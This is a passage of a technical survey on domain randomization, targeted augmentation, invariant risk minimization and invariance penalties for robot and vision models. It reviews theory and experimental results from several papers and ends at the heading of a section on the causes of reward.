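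The number of trees is unrelated to the species across all possible cameras. But among a few cameras, the one with three trees may happen to stand where elephants live. More photographs from the same cameras won't remove this coincidence, just as more frames from one simulated episode don't add draws of the lamp.

Gao and colleagues analyse this effect in a linear model with unlimited data from each of D training domains. They compare each trained model's error in new domains with that of the best possible model. Let L be the extra error from ignoring every feature that differs between domains:

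L = τ²γ²‖β‖² / (1 + γ²).

Here τ² is the variance of the domain features between domains, γ² is the ratio of that variance to the variance within a domain, and β contains the true weights of the useful domain features. With domain-invariant augmentation, the excess error is exactly L, however many domains there are. With generic augmentation or none, it is at least L(1 − D/p) when D is smaller than p, the total number of domain features. With targeted augmentation, it shrinks roughly in proportion to log(D)/D once D is large compared with the number of useful domain features.

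Gao and colleagues ran simulations with five useful domain features, 500 spurious ones and γ² = 10. For these values and 200 training domains, the formulas give a loss of L for domain-invariant augmentation, at least 0.60L for no augmentation and at most 0.06L for targeted augmentation. But domain-invariant augmentation, which randomizes every domain feature, did better than no augmentation when the simulations had few domains and only 5,000 examples in total.

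The experiments with real data used three tasks. On iWildCam, which contains wildlife photographs, the targeted augmentation cut out each animal and pasted it onto a background from another camera that had also photographed that species. On Camelyon17, which contains microscope images of tissue from different hospitals, it varied the colour of the stain. On BirdCalls, it pasted bird calls onto other recordings from the same region and varied the recording level.

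Targeted augmentation reached 90.5% accuracy on new hospitals, compared with 75.3% for the best other method tested. The two wildlife tasks use macro F1, a score that combines false alarms and misses and counts rare species as much as common ones. It rose from 33.3 to 36.5 on iWildCam and from 31.8 to 37.8 on BirdCalls. The gains were smaller for CLIP, a large model pretrained on images and text, at 1.1 points on Camelyon17 and 2.0 on iWildCam.

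A further test isolated the effect of habitat. Pasting animals onto backgrounds from any camera scored 34.7 on iWildCam, compared with 36.5 for the targeted version and 30.2 for no augmentation. On BirdCalls, the corresponding scores were 33.7, 37.8 and 27.8. Randomizing habitat was clearly better than no augmentation, but it scored a few points lower than the targeted version because habitat helps identify an animal that is blurred or half hidden. For example, a camera in Guatemala won't have photographed a wild elephant.

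Habitat in these photographs plays much the same causal role as the pasture behind the cow. It doesn't make an animal an elephant, so a strictly causal approach would randomize it. Gao and colleagues preserve it because they want good average performance on new cameras of the same general kind, where habitat will still be associated with species. Ilse and colleagues want a model that works even when that association no longer holds. As in the linear example, the better choice depends on where the model will be used. A robot that will work only in kitchens might reasonably use the fact that cups tend to stand on counters.

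Targeted augmentation requires someone to know which features are spurious. In *Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this requirement. A Fourier transform splits an image into waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). The phases carry most of the visible structure. Wang and colleagues mix the amplitudes of one image with those of an image from another domain, keep the first image's phases, and blend the result with a pixel-by-pixel mixture of the two images.

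Their method scored 36.3 on iWildCam, 96.3% on Camelyon17 and 38.3 on BirdCalls, about the same as the targeted augmentations of Gao and colleagues on the two wildlife tasks and better on the tissue images. However, they had also pretrained their models on unlabelled images from the target domains. With this pretraining and no mixing, the model reached 91.4% on Camelyon17, so pretraining could account for most of the difference there. Mixing did help on the wildlife tasks, where the scores without it were 31.2 and 30.1. It is hard to say which intervention mixing imitates, since no single change to a landscape would swap its wave amplitudes for those of another. The engineer also has to tune the method's two mixing ratios.

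### What a simulator can change

All of these edits are what Mozifian and colleagues call post-rendering interventions, which work on any image without a simulator. Rendering interventions need a simulator, but they are easier to keep valid. Mozifian and colleagues prove that a change is safe if it leaves the environment "bisimilar" to the original, meaning that the same actions still lead to equivalent states and the same rewards. A simulator stores the goal, the table and the reward separately, so a program can recolour the table without changing the red goal. Software that edits a photograph must first work out which pixels belong to the goal. In Mozifian and colleagues' simulated tests, both kinds of intervention improved performance in new environments.

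A simulator also contains information that a single image lacks. Moving a lamp in the simulator moves the shadows and highlights, and where they fall depends on the shape and material of every object. Moving the camera reveals hidden surfaces. Colour jitter, which randomly varies an image's brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, cannot reproduce either change. *Physically-based Lighting Generation for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) compares colour jitter with a method that generates physically plausible new lighting for recorded robot demonstrations. Under lighting that the robot had not seen in training, the physical method performed 33% better on average. Policies trained with colour jitter often reached the object but consistently failed to complete the pick-and-place task.

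*Novel Demonstration Generation with Gaussian Splatting Enables Robust One-Shot Manipulation* (2025) builds a three-dimensional model of a real scene and changes the lighting and the objects' positions in it. Policies trained this way succeeded more than 80% of the time on average under varied lighting and clearly outperformed policies trained with colour jitter. They were also trained on 3,200 generated demonstrations with varied object positions, so the lighting changes can't explain the whole difference.

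Image editing can reproduce a lighting change exactly in one special case. Light from different lamps adds up, so a photograph taken with two lamps on is the sum of two photographs taken with one lamp each, provided that the camera records true brightness. In *RoboLight*, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) used this to turn 2,800 real robot episodes into 196,000 synthetic ones. A weighted sum of two recordings equals the recording that dimmer switches would have given, the kind of match that Ilse and colleagues require. The method needs a separate recording for each lamp, though, and mixing two recordings shows the scene lit by both lamps, not by a single lamp halfway between them.

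In *Benchmarking Domain Randomisation for Visual Sim-to-Real Transfer*, Alghonaim and Johns (2020) measured how much rendered effects matter for transfer. They trained networks on simulated images to estimate the position and orientation of simple objects, then tested them on real photographs. Without directional lamps in the simulator, the average position error across the image was 4.4 centimetres. Adding lamps reduced it to 1.4 centimetres, and better shadows, smoother edges and a little image noise reduced it further to 0.5. In cluttered real scenes, networks trained with random photographs as backgrounds did about as badly as those trained with plain colours. Combining random textures with simulated distractor objects worked best.

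These results are compatible with the claim that random settings need not look realistic, because randomization changes only q(n), the distribution of the nuisance, and not p(x | s, n), the rendering process. An implausible lamp position is just an unusual value of n and may do no harm. But if the renderer doesn't produce shadows, p(x | s, n) is wrong, and no choice of random lamp positions will teach a network what a shadow looks like.

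Editing an image also can't change the events that follow it in a recording. Software can make a cardboard box in a video look like steel, but the recorded arm will still lift it just as easily. A simulator can make the box heavier and compute how it responds to the same force.

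## How does randomization differ from invariant risk minimization, and does combining them help?

An engineer can randomize a nuisance variable, or edit it in a photograph, only if they know what it is and can change it. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) requires neither. It uses data from several sources, called environments, and searches for a way of predicting the target that works equally well in all of them. Randomization breaks the link between the nuisance and the target, whereas IRM leaves the link in the data and is meant to detect that it varies across environments.

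Engineers can combine the two by training in a randomized simulator and adding a penalty for predictions or features that vary with the nuisance. In theory, this penalty is often redundant. In practice, penalties that compare images of the same scene have helped robots considerably, but there is little evidence that IRM-style penalties help.

### From invariant causal prediction to IRM

IRM grew out of invariant causal prediction, which Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen introduced in 2016. Suppose we want to predict how far a box slides when a robot pushes it. We can measure the force of the push, which is a cause of the distance, and the loudness of the scraping, which is an effect. Moving everything to a room with more echo changes how loud a given slide sounds, but not how far a given push sends the box. A formula based on force therefore works in both rooms, with errors of the same size,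 while a formula based on loudness has to change. Invariant causal prediction tests every subset of the measured variables to find those for which the same formula works in every environment, with errors of the same size. It assumes that the environments may differ in any way except in how the direct causes produce the target.

The method needs a list of meaningful variables, but a robot's camera supplies only pixels. The number of subsets also doubles with each added variable, so 20 variables give more than a million subsets.

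Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, proposed a way around both problems. A network learns a representation Φ of the input, with a final layer w on top that turns it into a prediction. IRM then solves

minimize Σ R_e(w ∘ Φ) over all environments e, where w must be the best possible final layer for Φ in every environment.

Here R_e is the average loss in environment e. For squared error, the constraint means that the average value of the target, given the representation, is the same in every environment.

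In the example of the laboratory with a morning shift, a blurry outline X1 and the direction of the light N both help to predict an object's position Y. Suppose there is a second laboratory where the light tracks the objects only half as strongly: N = Y/2 + noise, with enough noise that the light varies as much as in the first. Ordinary training, which this literature calls empirical risk minimization (ERM), pools the two datasets and gives the outline a weight of 0.35 and the light a weight of 0.39. The ideal weight on the light is higher in the first laboratory and lower in the second, so this model isn't the best one for either. The outline has the same relation to the position in both. The IRM solution uses only the outline, with a weight of 1/2, which is the same solution that training with random lights produced.

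The constraint is hard to enforce, because every environment needs its own optimization inside the main one. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use an approximation, IRMv1, in which Φ outputs the prediction itself and w is a single number fixed at 1. The training loss becomes

Σ [ R_e(Φ) + λ · (dR_e(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ].

The derivative measures whether multiplying all the predictions by some constant would reduce the loss in that environment. In the example, the pooled model would have a lower loss if its predictions were 4% larger in the first laboratory and 5% smaller in the second, so it is penalized. Rescaling the outline-only model's predictions wouldn't reduce its loss in either laboratory. Setting λ to zero gives ERM, and a larger λ puts more weight on invariance.

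V-REx, which Krueger and colleagues proposed in 2020, penalizes differences in the losses themselves:

Σ R_e + β · Var(R_1, …, R_m).

The pooled model's errors in the two laboratories are 0.23 and 0.48, while the outline-only model's error is 0.50 in both, so a large β also selects the outline-only model. V-REx can go wrong when one environment is harder than the other. If the second laboratory recorded the objects' true positions less precisely, even the right model would have a larger error there. Unlike IRM, V-REx would penalize the model for that difference.

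### Stable correlations and broken ones

Suppose the second laboratory has the same morning shift as the first, so the light is equally correlated with the objects in both. The ERM weights, which rely mostly on the light, are now the best weights in each laboratory. They satisfy IRM's constraint, and IRM returns them unchanged, so the model still fails in a room where the correlation flips. Adding data from a hundred such laboratories wouldn't change the result, because IRM can't remove a nuisance whose relation to the target is the same in every environment.

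Splitting one dataset doesn't necessarily help. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that two random halves follow the same distribution, so comparing them reveals nothing. Splitting by an arbitrary variable does create differences, but it can introduce new spurious correlations or destroy the relation that matters.

Randomizing the light in a simulator requires only one environment, while IRM needs several. The simulator's images can also be pooled and shuffled, since light and position are already unrelated, whereas shuffling images across environments would erase the differences that IRM depends on. IRM has the advantage for nuisances that nobody can control or has thought of. For example, if 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on pasture and 90% in another's, that difference may be enough for IRM to identify pasture as an unreliable feature, without anyone having to change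 the backgrounds.

IRM can also make up for incomplete randomization. When the simulator randomized the light in only half of the samples, ordinary training still gave the light some weight. If the engineer treats the two halves as separate environments, IRM sets the light's weight to zero because the light's relation to the position differs between them. Training on the randomized half alone would also remove that weight, so IRM is useful here mainly when that half is small. An engineer might try IRM with a few simulated images under random lights and many real photographs. But simulated and real images differ in other ways, and IRM would also discard useful features whose relation to the target changed between them.

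### How many environments does IRM need?

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studies a model in which a label of +1 or −1 comes with two groups of features. Invariant features have the same relation to the label in every environment, while the relation of environmental features to the label changes between environments. The learner receives a mixture of the two groups and has unlimited data from E environments.

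If the mixture is linear, IRM finds the best invariant predictor whenever E is greater than d, the number of environmental feature dimensions. If E is d or less, the IRM solution relies on environmental features, because some predictor that uses only those features satisfies the constraint and has a lower training loss than the best invariant predictor.

The two laboratories meet this threshold, with two environments and one nuisance. Meeting it is harder with images, because the colours of a table, a floor and a wall, with three components each, make nine nuisance dimensions before any lamps or textures are counted. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complex data to have far more environmental dimensions than environments.

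Arjovsky and colleagues proved a guarantee for linear models but could not extend it to nonlinear ones. For nonlinear mixtures, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that some predictor nearly minimizes the penalized loss and almost matches the best invariant predictor on the training data, but gives the same answers as ERM on nearly all inputs in any environment far enough from the training environments. If the correlations flip there, its accuracy is close to zero. The proof doesn't show that training would find this predictor, but it does mean that a low IRM loss guarantees little about new environments unless the training environments roughly cover the possibilities. Domain randomization relies on the same kind of coverage, so in theory IRM does not remove the need for it.

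IRMv1 can fail even when there are plenty of environments. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) simplified Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues had designed to test IRM, to two input bits, one for the type of digit (low or high) and one for its colour. In the original proportions, colour predicts the label better than the digit does during training, and the version of IRM with a linear final layer correctly ignores colour. Kamath and colleagues then changed the proportions so that the digit predicted the label better. The digit matched the label 90% of the time, while colour matched it 80% of the time in one training environment, 75% in the other and only 10% in the test environment. The losses below are half the mean squared error.

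| Method | Loss in first training environment | Loss in second training environment | Loss in test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM with a linear final layer | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always predicting zero | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The linear version, which IRMv1 approaches as λ grows, relied on colour even more than ERM did. It checks only whether rescaling the predictions would help, and some predictors that use colour pass this check in every environment. The result stays the same however many environments are added, as long as colour matches the label more than 72% of the time in each. The failure was milder when Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on the corresponding images, where IRMv1 did about as well as ERM.

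IRM is also sensitive to sampling error. In another two-bit example, linear IRM found the right predictor from the exact probabilities. When those probabilities shifted by at most half a percentage point, as they would in a finite sample, it returned the predictor that always outputs zero. A moderate λ can make IRMv1 more tolerant of such errors, but Kamath and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose λ. Arjovsky and colleagues had chosen theirs using results that included performance in the test environment.

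In 2021, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the four people who proposed IRM, found that ERM with modern networks and data augmentation did as well as the best methods for generalizing to new domains. IRM has done better in more recent work where researchers designed the environments for it. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) planted misleading clues in three collections of texts using three causal mechanisms, two of which involved inserting telltale words. The strength of each clue differed between the two training environments, and the clue pointed to the wrong label in the test data. IRM beat ERM in all nine combinations of collection and mechanism, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. On data like the training data, it lost 2.2 to 11.7 points.

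These were favourable conditions, since Grunenwald and colleagues trained only a linear layer on top of a frozen language model and ensured that the clue's strength varied. In earlier studies they review, IRM brought little benefit when the environments were natural categories, such as genres of text. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) also describes IRM's advantage as limited "in the wild", because it depends on the amount of data and on how common and how strong the spurious correlation is. Lopez-Paz (2026) still defends the general principle in *Against All Likelihood*, arguing that we should judge whether a statement is true by its invariance across environments, not by its probability under a single distribution. The objections of Rosenfeld, Kamath and their colleagues do not refute that principle, since they concern what a training objective can extract from a limited set of environments.

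### When can a penalty improve on randomization?

Suppose a simulator draws the nuisance N independently of the task-relevant state, and a network can read the state from the image without knowing N. Then, with unlimited data and perfect optimization, adding IRM to full randomization has no benefit. We can treat each setting of N as an environment. The best predictor overall uses only the state, and the relation between the state and the right answer is the same in every environment. This predictor is therefore also the best one in each environment, so its IRM penalty is zero. Because the penalty is never negative, adding it can't give any other predictor a lower total loss.

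V-REx could even do harm if dim lamps make objects harder to see. The best predictor would then have a larger error in dim light, and V-REx would favour a worse predictor whose errors were more equal.

The same reasoning applies to a paired penalty. The simulator renders one state under two settings of N, and the training loss penalizes any difference between the network's outputs. A predictor that uses only the state gives the same output for both images and incurs no penalty.

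The argument has two exceptions even with unlimited data. First, several predictors may be equally good, and a penalty can determine which one is learned. In the grid with two equally good paths, the irrelevant number sometimes affected which path randomized agents took, but it never did when they were trained with Slaoui and colleagues' penalty.

Second, the learner may need the nuisance but have only an inexact measurement of it. In the example where X1 = Y + N and X2 is a noisy reading of the lamp, the randomized model's predictions still shifted somewhat with the lamp. If each lamp setting counts as an environment, IRM's constraint forces the weights to 1/2 and −1/2, and the lamp cancels out. We got the same predictor, with the same loss of accuracy, from the "uncorrelating representation" of Puli and colleagues.

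In all other cases, a penalty can help only because real training is imperfect. A simulator may sample too few settings, so some nuisances match the right answers by chance. IRM is a weak remedy for this because it needs more environments than nuisance dimensions, and each environment must contain enough data to determine its own best final layer. Using paired images takes less data. In a linear model with nine nuisance dimensions, nine suitable pairs of images are enough to force every nuisance weight to zero. The engineer has to know that both images in a pair show the same state, which is easy to arrange in a simulator but much harder with ordinary photographs.

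Training may also fail to find a policy that ignores the nuisance, even when one exists and the data favour it. A penalty can then give a more direct signal than the reward, which measures only how well the agent's actions turned out.

### Penalties in randomized simulators

The experiments of Slaoui and colleagues illustrate this last problem. Their penalized agent practised the task on only one background, and the random colours entered its training only through the penalty. The loss is

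L(θ) = L_RL(θ) + λ · E‖f(s) − f(φ(s))‖²,

where L_RL is the usual reinforcement-learning loss, s is an image with the standard background, φ(s) is the same image with a random background, and f gives the activity of the network's last hidden layer.

They justify the penalty with a bound on how much an agent's returns can vary. Let K be the largest change in the policy's action probabilities, per unit of change in the image, between any two backgrounds. If no reward is larger than r in absolute value, and the agent discounts future rewards by a factor γ per step, the expected returns on two backgrounds differ by at most

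2rK / (1 − γ)²

times the largest difference between the two versions of any image. The penalty is meant to reduce K, and in a small grid world, a larger λ did reduce both the bound and the measured difference in returns.

In the car-racing game, agents trained with ordinary randomization over all background colours failed to learn, but the penalized agents drove successfully on the standard background and on recoloured ones. A larger λ gave better scores on the recoloured backgrounds. Dropout, a common regularization method that disables random parts of the network during training, improved generalization only slightly. Agents whose training concentrated on the backgrounds where they were doing badly failed to learn, like those trained with ordinary randomization.

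The comparison isn't entirely fair, because learning to drive on one background is easier than learning to drive on thousands. The results show that this agent could learn invariance from a penalty when it could not from rewards, but not what the penalty would add to an agent that randomization had already trained successfully. The penalty also did not extend the range of colours that an agent could handle. The penalized and randomized pole-balancing agents both did badly on greys darker than any in their training range.

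Mozifian and colleagues tested a fuller combination, in which the agent acts in randomized scenes and also has an explicit invariance objective. Their method, Intervention-based Invariant Transfer learning (IBIT), randomizes the table and background in the simulator, applies random crops and shifts to the images, and trains a network to encode each image as a list of numbers. The objective compares random pairs of images and sets a target for the distance between their encodings:

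distance = difference in predicted reward + γ · difference between predicted next states.

Two images of the same arm position in front of different walls lead to the same reward and the same next state, so their target distance is zero. The method learns to predict rewards and next states from experience, so it doesn't need labels showing which images share a state or which scene each image came from. A second version, IBIT-REx, adds the V-REx penalty to these prediction errors and therefore needs the scene labels.

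Mozifian and colleagues compared both versions of IBIT with DrQ, a method that used the same randomized scenes and image augmentations without an invariance objective. In simulation, they trained 10 agents per method on four tasks with a Sawyer robot arm and one with a Jaco arm. The policies without an invariance objective overfitted to the training scenes and did badly in new ones, while both versions of IBIT generalized. Which version did better depended on the task and training settings, and no method reliably learned to open a window. The simulator used only five scenes at a time and replaced them at intervals, so randomization alone may have fallen short because there were too few environments.

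On the real Jaco arm, with no real training data, IBIT touched the target in 8 of 10 attempts, IBIT-REx in 7 and DrQ in 5. If IBIT and DrQ were equally reliable, chance would produce a gap this large in IBIT's favour about one time in six. Mozifian and colleagues also tested only the best policy from each method, so the figures can't be used to judge how much the result depended on a lucky training run. The simulations are better evidence that the invariance objective helped. There is no clear sign that V-REx added anything to it, and Mozifian and colleagues report that V-REx made training volatile, probably because its penalties were large early on.

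### Penalties in larger robot models

In *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization*, Yang, Finn and Sadigh (2025) trained the same robot model on the same images with and without an invariance objective. The objective pulls together the encodings of one scene seen from different cameras, under different lights or with different clutter, and pushes apart the encodings of different scenes. The images can be static, so the simulator that produces them doesn't need accurate physics.

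One test used recordings from DROID, a large public collection of robot demonstrations. A robot that learned by imitation from its own demonstrations plus the DROID recordings succeeded about 20% of the time at putting a pen in a cup from new camera positions and 30% of the time at putting a book in a container. With the invariance method and the same recordings, the rates rose to 60% and 70%. The gains are large, though each method had only 20 attempts.

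Yang and colleagues' method also trains the network to predict camera positions and object locations. In a separate test, leaving out these extra tasks lowered success by about 29 percentage points on average, so matching encodings was not the only thing that helped. Increasing the number of static scenes from 100 to 10,000 raised success with new camera positions from 27% to 43%, so variety still mattered.

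Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, provide the most detailed comparison. A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a large model that turns camera images and a verbal instruction into robot actions. Their method, DILL, first trains two encoders on short video clips of robots:

- The task encoder learns to give similar outputs for one clip under two different visual conditions, such as two viewpoints or two backgrounds.
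- The domain encoder learns to give similar outputs for two different clips under the same visual condition.

A further loss penalizes correlation between the two encoders' outputs. The encoders then help train the robot's policy, which has to predict the task encoder's output for the next few frames from the current image and the instruction. The policy also forms a summary of the current scene, and another loss penalizes correlation between this summary and the domain encoder's output. The policy chooses its actions based on the prediction and the summary. It does not use the encoders after training.

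Kim and colleagues trained the same underlying model on the same augmented recordings by plain imitation, to separate the effect of the objective from that of the data. They then fine-tuned both models on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, and tested them on LIBERO-Plus, which changes the tasks' appearance. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Model | Unchanged scenes | New cameras | New lighting | New backgrounds | Sensor noise | Average of the four changes |
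|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation, same augmented data | 82.0 | 39.3 | 56.8 | 50.5 | 6.3 | 38.2 |
| DILL | 81.6 | 68.4 | 69.4 | 70.0 | 68.7 | 69.1 |

The models did equally well on unchanged scenes, so DILL isn't simply better at the tasks. About half of its average advantage comes from sensor noise, but it was ahead by 13 to 29 points on the other changes too.

This experiment still does not test adding a penalty to full randomization, because only the pretraining recordings were augmented. The models then learned the final tasks from ordinary LIBERO recordings. During that stage, plain imitation had no loss term that encouraged invariance, while DILL's losses continued to apply. The result suggests that an invariance objective can preserve the benefit of earlier variation after the variation stops, which is useful because engineers often fine-tune large pretrained models on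 small, uniform datasets.

The benefit was also limited to the kinds of change the objective covered. On LIBERO-Plus tasks with reworded instructions, DILL succeeded 2.9% of the time, compared with 70.5% for OpenVLA-OFT, another VLA model.

### A test for shortcuts

Low success under a new camera could mean that the robot relies on a shortcut, or only that the new view is harder. Kim and colleagues therefore used a test in which relying on a shortcut leads to a recognizable mistake. During fine-tuning, the robot saw five LIBERO tasks only from cameras on the left and five others only from cameras on the right. In the main test, they swapped the sides. If the robot relies on the viewpoint instead of the instruction, it performs a task from the group it saw from that side during fine-tuning. The last column of the table gives the rate of this mistake, and the other columns give success rates.

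| Model | Training views | New central view | Swapped views | Shortcut mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 68% | 22% | 0% | 73% |
| Plain imitation with augmented data | 82% | 10% | 2% | 69% |
| Prediction of ordinary video features | 76% | 24% | 0% | 65% |
| DILL without the scene-summary component | 60% | 44% | 44% | 6% |
| DILL without prediction of future frames | 50% | 62% | 62% | 3% |
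| DILL | 66% | 62% | 58% | 5% |

Augmented pretraining data barely reduced the shortcut mistakes. The causal account predicts this, because varying the viewpoint in the pretraining data doesn't remove the link between viewpoint and task in the fine-tuning data. IRM could not have found the shortcut in the fine-tuning data either, since each group of tasks always appeared on the same side. DILL avoided the shortcut because its encoders were trained on the same clip from different viewpoints during pretraining and learned to separate viewpoint from task. Predicting future features did not help when those features still contained the viewpoint.

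The test gave similar results on a real arm. The robot had seen instructions about red targets only from the left and instructions about blue targets only from the right. With the sides swapped, plain imitation followed the instruction 30% of the time and went for the wrong colour 47% of the time. DILL followed it 80% of the time and never went for the wrong colour. A version that used the task encoder's output for the current frames instead of future ones did just as well, so the improvement in this test came from invariance, not prediction.

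DILL also changed the features inside the network. Kim and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to identify the viewpoint, lighting or sensor noise from the features the policy used to choose its actions. The classifiers were right 64% of the time for plain imitation and 25% for DILL, compared with about 22% for guessing. Besides producing stable outputs, DILL therefore comes closer than plain imitation to discarding the nuisance information.

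Invariance hurts performance when it discards useful information. In the shortcut test, the version of DILL with the fewest shortcut mistakes succeeded in only 50% of attempts from the training views, compared with 82% for plain imitation on the same augmented data. Kim and colleagues warn that overly strong invariance can remove information the robot needs, because the same background pattern may be irrelevant in one task and part of the relevant scene in another. They recommend objectives that take context into account.

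## What can be proved about the features that survive?

An invariance penalty pushes a network to discard the lighting, but it doesn't determine what the network will keep. Causal representation learning addresses this question by trying to recover the variables behind raw observations, such as the object positions and lamp directions behind an image, and how those variables affect one another. Many of its theorems concern identifiability, which is whether even unlimited data could determine those variables.

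Images alone are often not enough to identify the separate factors that produced them. Suppose an object's position a and a lamp's direction b are independent, and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The mixtures (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 are then also independent and have the same distribution. A network that describes every image by these two mixtures fits the data exactly as well as one that separates the object from the lamp, and more images won't help choose between them.

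Pairs of images that show the same object position under different lamps can help. Both mixtures change from one image to the other, and only a quantity that depends on the position alone always stays the same.

### Content and style

Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, turned this idea into a theorem. In self-supervised learning, nobody labels the images, and a network learns by comparing two views of each one. Von Kügelgen and colleagues divide the hidden variables behind an image into content c, which is always the same in both views, and style s, which may change:

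x = f(c, s) and x̃ = f(c, s̃).

Content may affect style, but not the other way around. The second view is a counterfactual. An ordinary intervention on the lamp produces some scene with a random lamp, whereas a counterfactual shows how this particular scene would have looked under another lamp. The intervention on style is "soft" because the new style may still depend on the content and the old style, as it does after a hue shift of a few degrees. A simulator can produce an exact counterfactual by rendering the same state twice with different styles.

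The network g turns an image into as many numbers between 0 and 1 as there are content variables. Training minimizes

E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x)).

The first term penalizes differences between the network's outputs for the two views. H is entropy, which is highest when the outputs spread evenly over the whole range, so the network can't minimize the loss by giving every image the same output. Popular contrastive methods approximately minimize this loss.

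By the theorem, any network g that minimizes the objective exactly has the form g(x) = h(c), where c is the content and h is an invertible function. The output therefore contains everything about the content and depends on nothing else. Von Kügelgen and colleagues call such content "block-identified". The output may still mix the content variables together. For example, an object's height and its distance from the camera might appear only as two mixtures, which a later layer can still separate.

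The proof first shows that some network achieves both perfect agreement and perfectly even outputs, so every minimizer must achieve both. If a minimizer's output depended on a style variable, the two members of some pairs would receive different outputs, which contradicts perfect agreement. The output therefore depends only on content, and it retains all of the content because it spreads evenly over all the available dimensions.

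The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The function f is smooth and invertible, so an image determines both its content and its style.
- The hidden variables are continuous, and practically every combination of their values can occur.
- Each style variable changes in some of the pairs, though not necessarily on its own, and its new value can fall anywhere in some neighbourhood of the old one.
- The engineer knows the number of content variables, has unlimited data and finds the best possible network.

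In some respects, this result needs weaker assumptions than the argument from independence. Style can be correlated with content, because the comparison is within a pair. Small changes are also enough in theory. When Ilse and colleagues rotated digits by up to 15 degrees, a classifier could still usually identify which set a digit came from. But if the outputs for a pair must match exactly, even a slight rotation rules out any output that varies with the angle.

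The theorem also covers cases where a network needs information about the nuisance to remove its effect. If the image contains X1 = Y + N and X2 = N, we can recover both Y and N, so f is invertible. The only outputs that stay the same when N changes are functions of X1 − X2, which is Y. If the image contains only X1, f isn't invertible and the guarantee doesn't apply.

For sim-to-real transfer, the theorem's main limitation is that it requires f to be the same function in training and in use. A real camera and a simulator's renderer are different functions, and the theorem does not constrain what the network does with images the renderer could never produce.

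Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested the theorem on artificial data with five content and five style variables. A regression on the network's output explained at least 98% of the variation in content in all four set-ups. It explained about 7% of the variation in style when all the variables were independent, 37% when they were correlated only within each group, and 80% when content also affected style. When content affects style, knowing the content helps predict the style, so an output that depends on content alone can still contain information about a nuisance, and the 80% need not be a failure. In the 37% case, content did not affect style, so the output must have depended partly on style itself.

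### What particular augmentations discard

The theorem concerns changes to hidden variables, whereas engineers edit images directly. To compare the two, von Kügelgen and colleagues created Causal3DIdent, a set of rendered images of seven kinds of object, including a teapot, a hare and a dragon. Each image is labelled with the object's position, rotation and hue, the spotlight's position and hue, and the background's hue. The object's properties depend on other variables. For example, hares tend to match the colours of their surroundings.

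They trained networks on pairs of images, made either by editing a finished image or by changing the hidden variables and rendering the scene again. They tried to predict each variable from the network's output. For class, the table shows the accuracy of a linear classifier, where guessing would give 0.14. For the other variables, it shows the proportion of variation that a regression could explain.

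| How the views differed | Class | Object position | Spotlight position | Object hue | Background hue | Object rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited: colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Rendered again: new hues | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Edited: large crops | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Edited: small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
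| Rendered again: new positions | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.29 |
| Edited: rotated image | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| Rendered again: new rotations | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.97 | 0.28 |
| Edited: small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

As expected, colour distortion removed information about hue, and crops removed information about position. Rotating the finished picture also moved the object within the frame, so the network lost information about the object's position as well as its orientation. Rendering the object at a new angle had much less effect on position information.

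With small crops, the classifier did no better than guessing at class, and only the background hue survived. Class should have survived as content, since cropping a picture of a hare doesn't turn it into a dragon. But two crops of one picture share a background colour, and the network could apparently match them by that alone. When colour distortion removed this shortcut, class became perfectly readable, and much of the position information that crops had seemed to destroy became readable too. What a network discards therefore depends on both the augmentation and the other clues that remain.

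Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap between theorem and experiment. An edited image may be one that f could never have produced, and a single edit often changes several hidden variables at once. But even with clean pairs, made by rendering scenes again with new positions, the regression couldn't recover the spotlight's hue at all, although the hue stayed the same within each pair.

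In the theorem, "content" means whatever the augmentations leave unchanged, whether or not it matters for the task. If an engineer varies the lamp and the table but not the wallpaper within each pair, the wallpaper is content, just like the position of the cup, and the ideal network must keep both. If the engineer trains with crops, an object's position may become style. This is convenient for naming the object, but a robot needs the position to pick it up. Von Kügelgen and colleagues point out that the choice of augmentation determines what counts as content and style, and they urge care in safety-critical uses such as medical imaging.

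The objective of a policy trained on rewards, by contrast, doesn't require it to keep all the content. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, describe every method of this kind as a task, which determines what information a representation must preserve, plus a constraint on its structure. In their experiments, the effect of a causal constraint depended strongly on the task it was paired with. Rewards require a policy to preserve only what it needs to choose actions, so the theorem about content doesn't determine whether the policy keeps or drops the wallpaper.

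### Finding the causes of the reward

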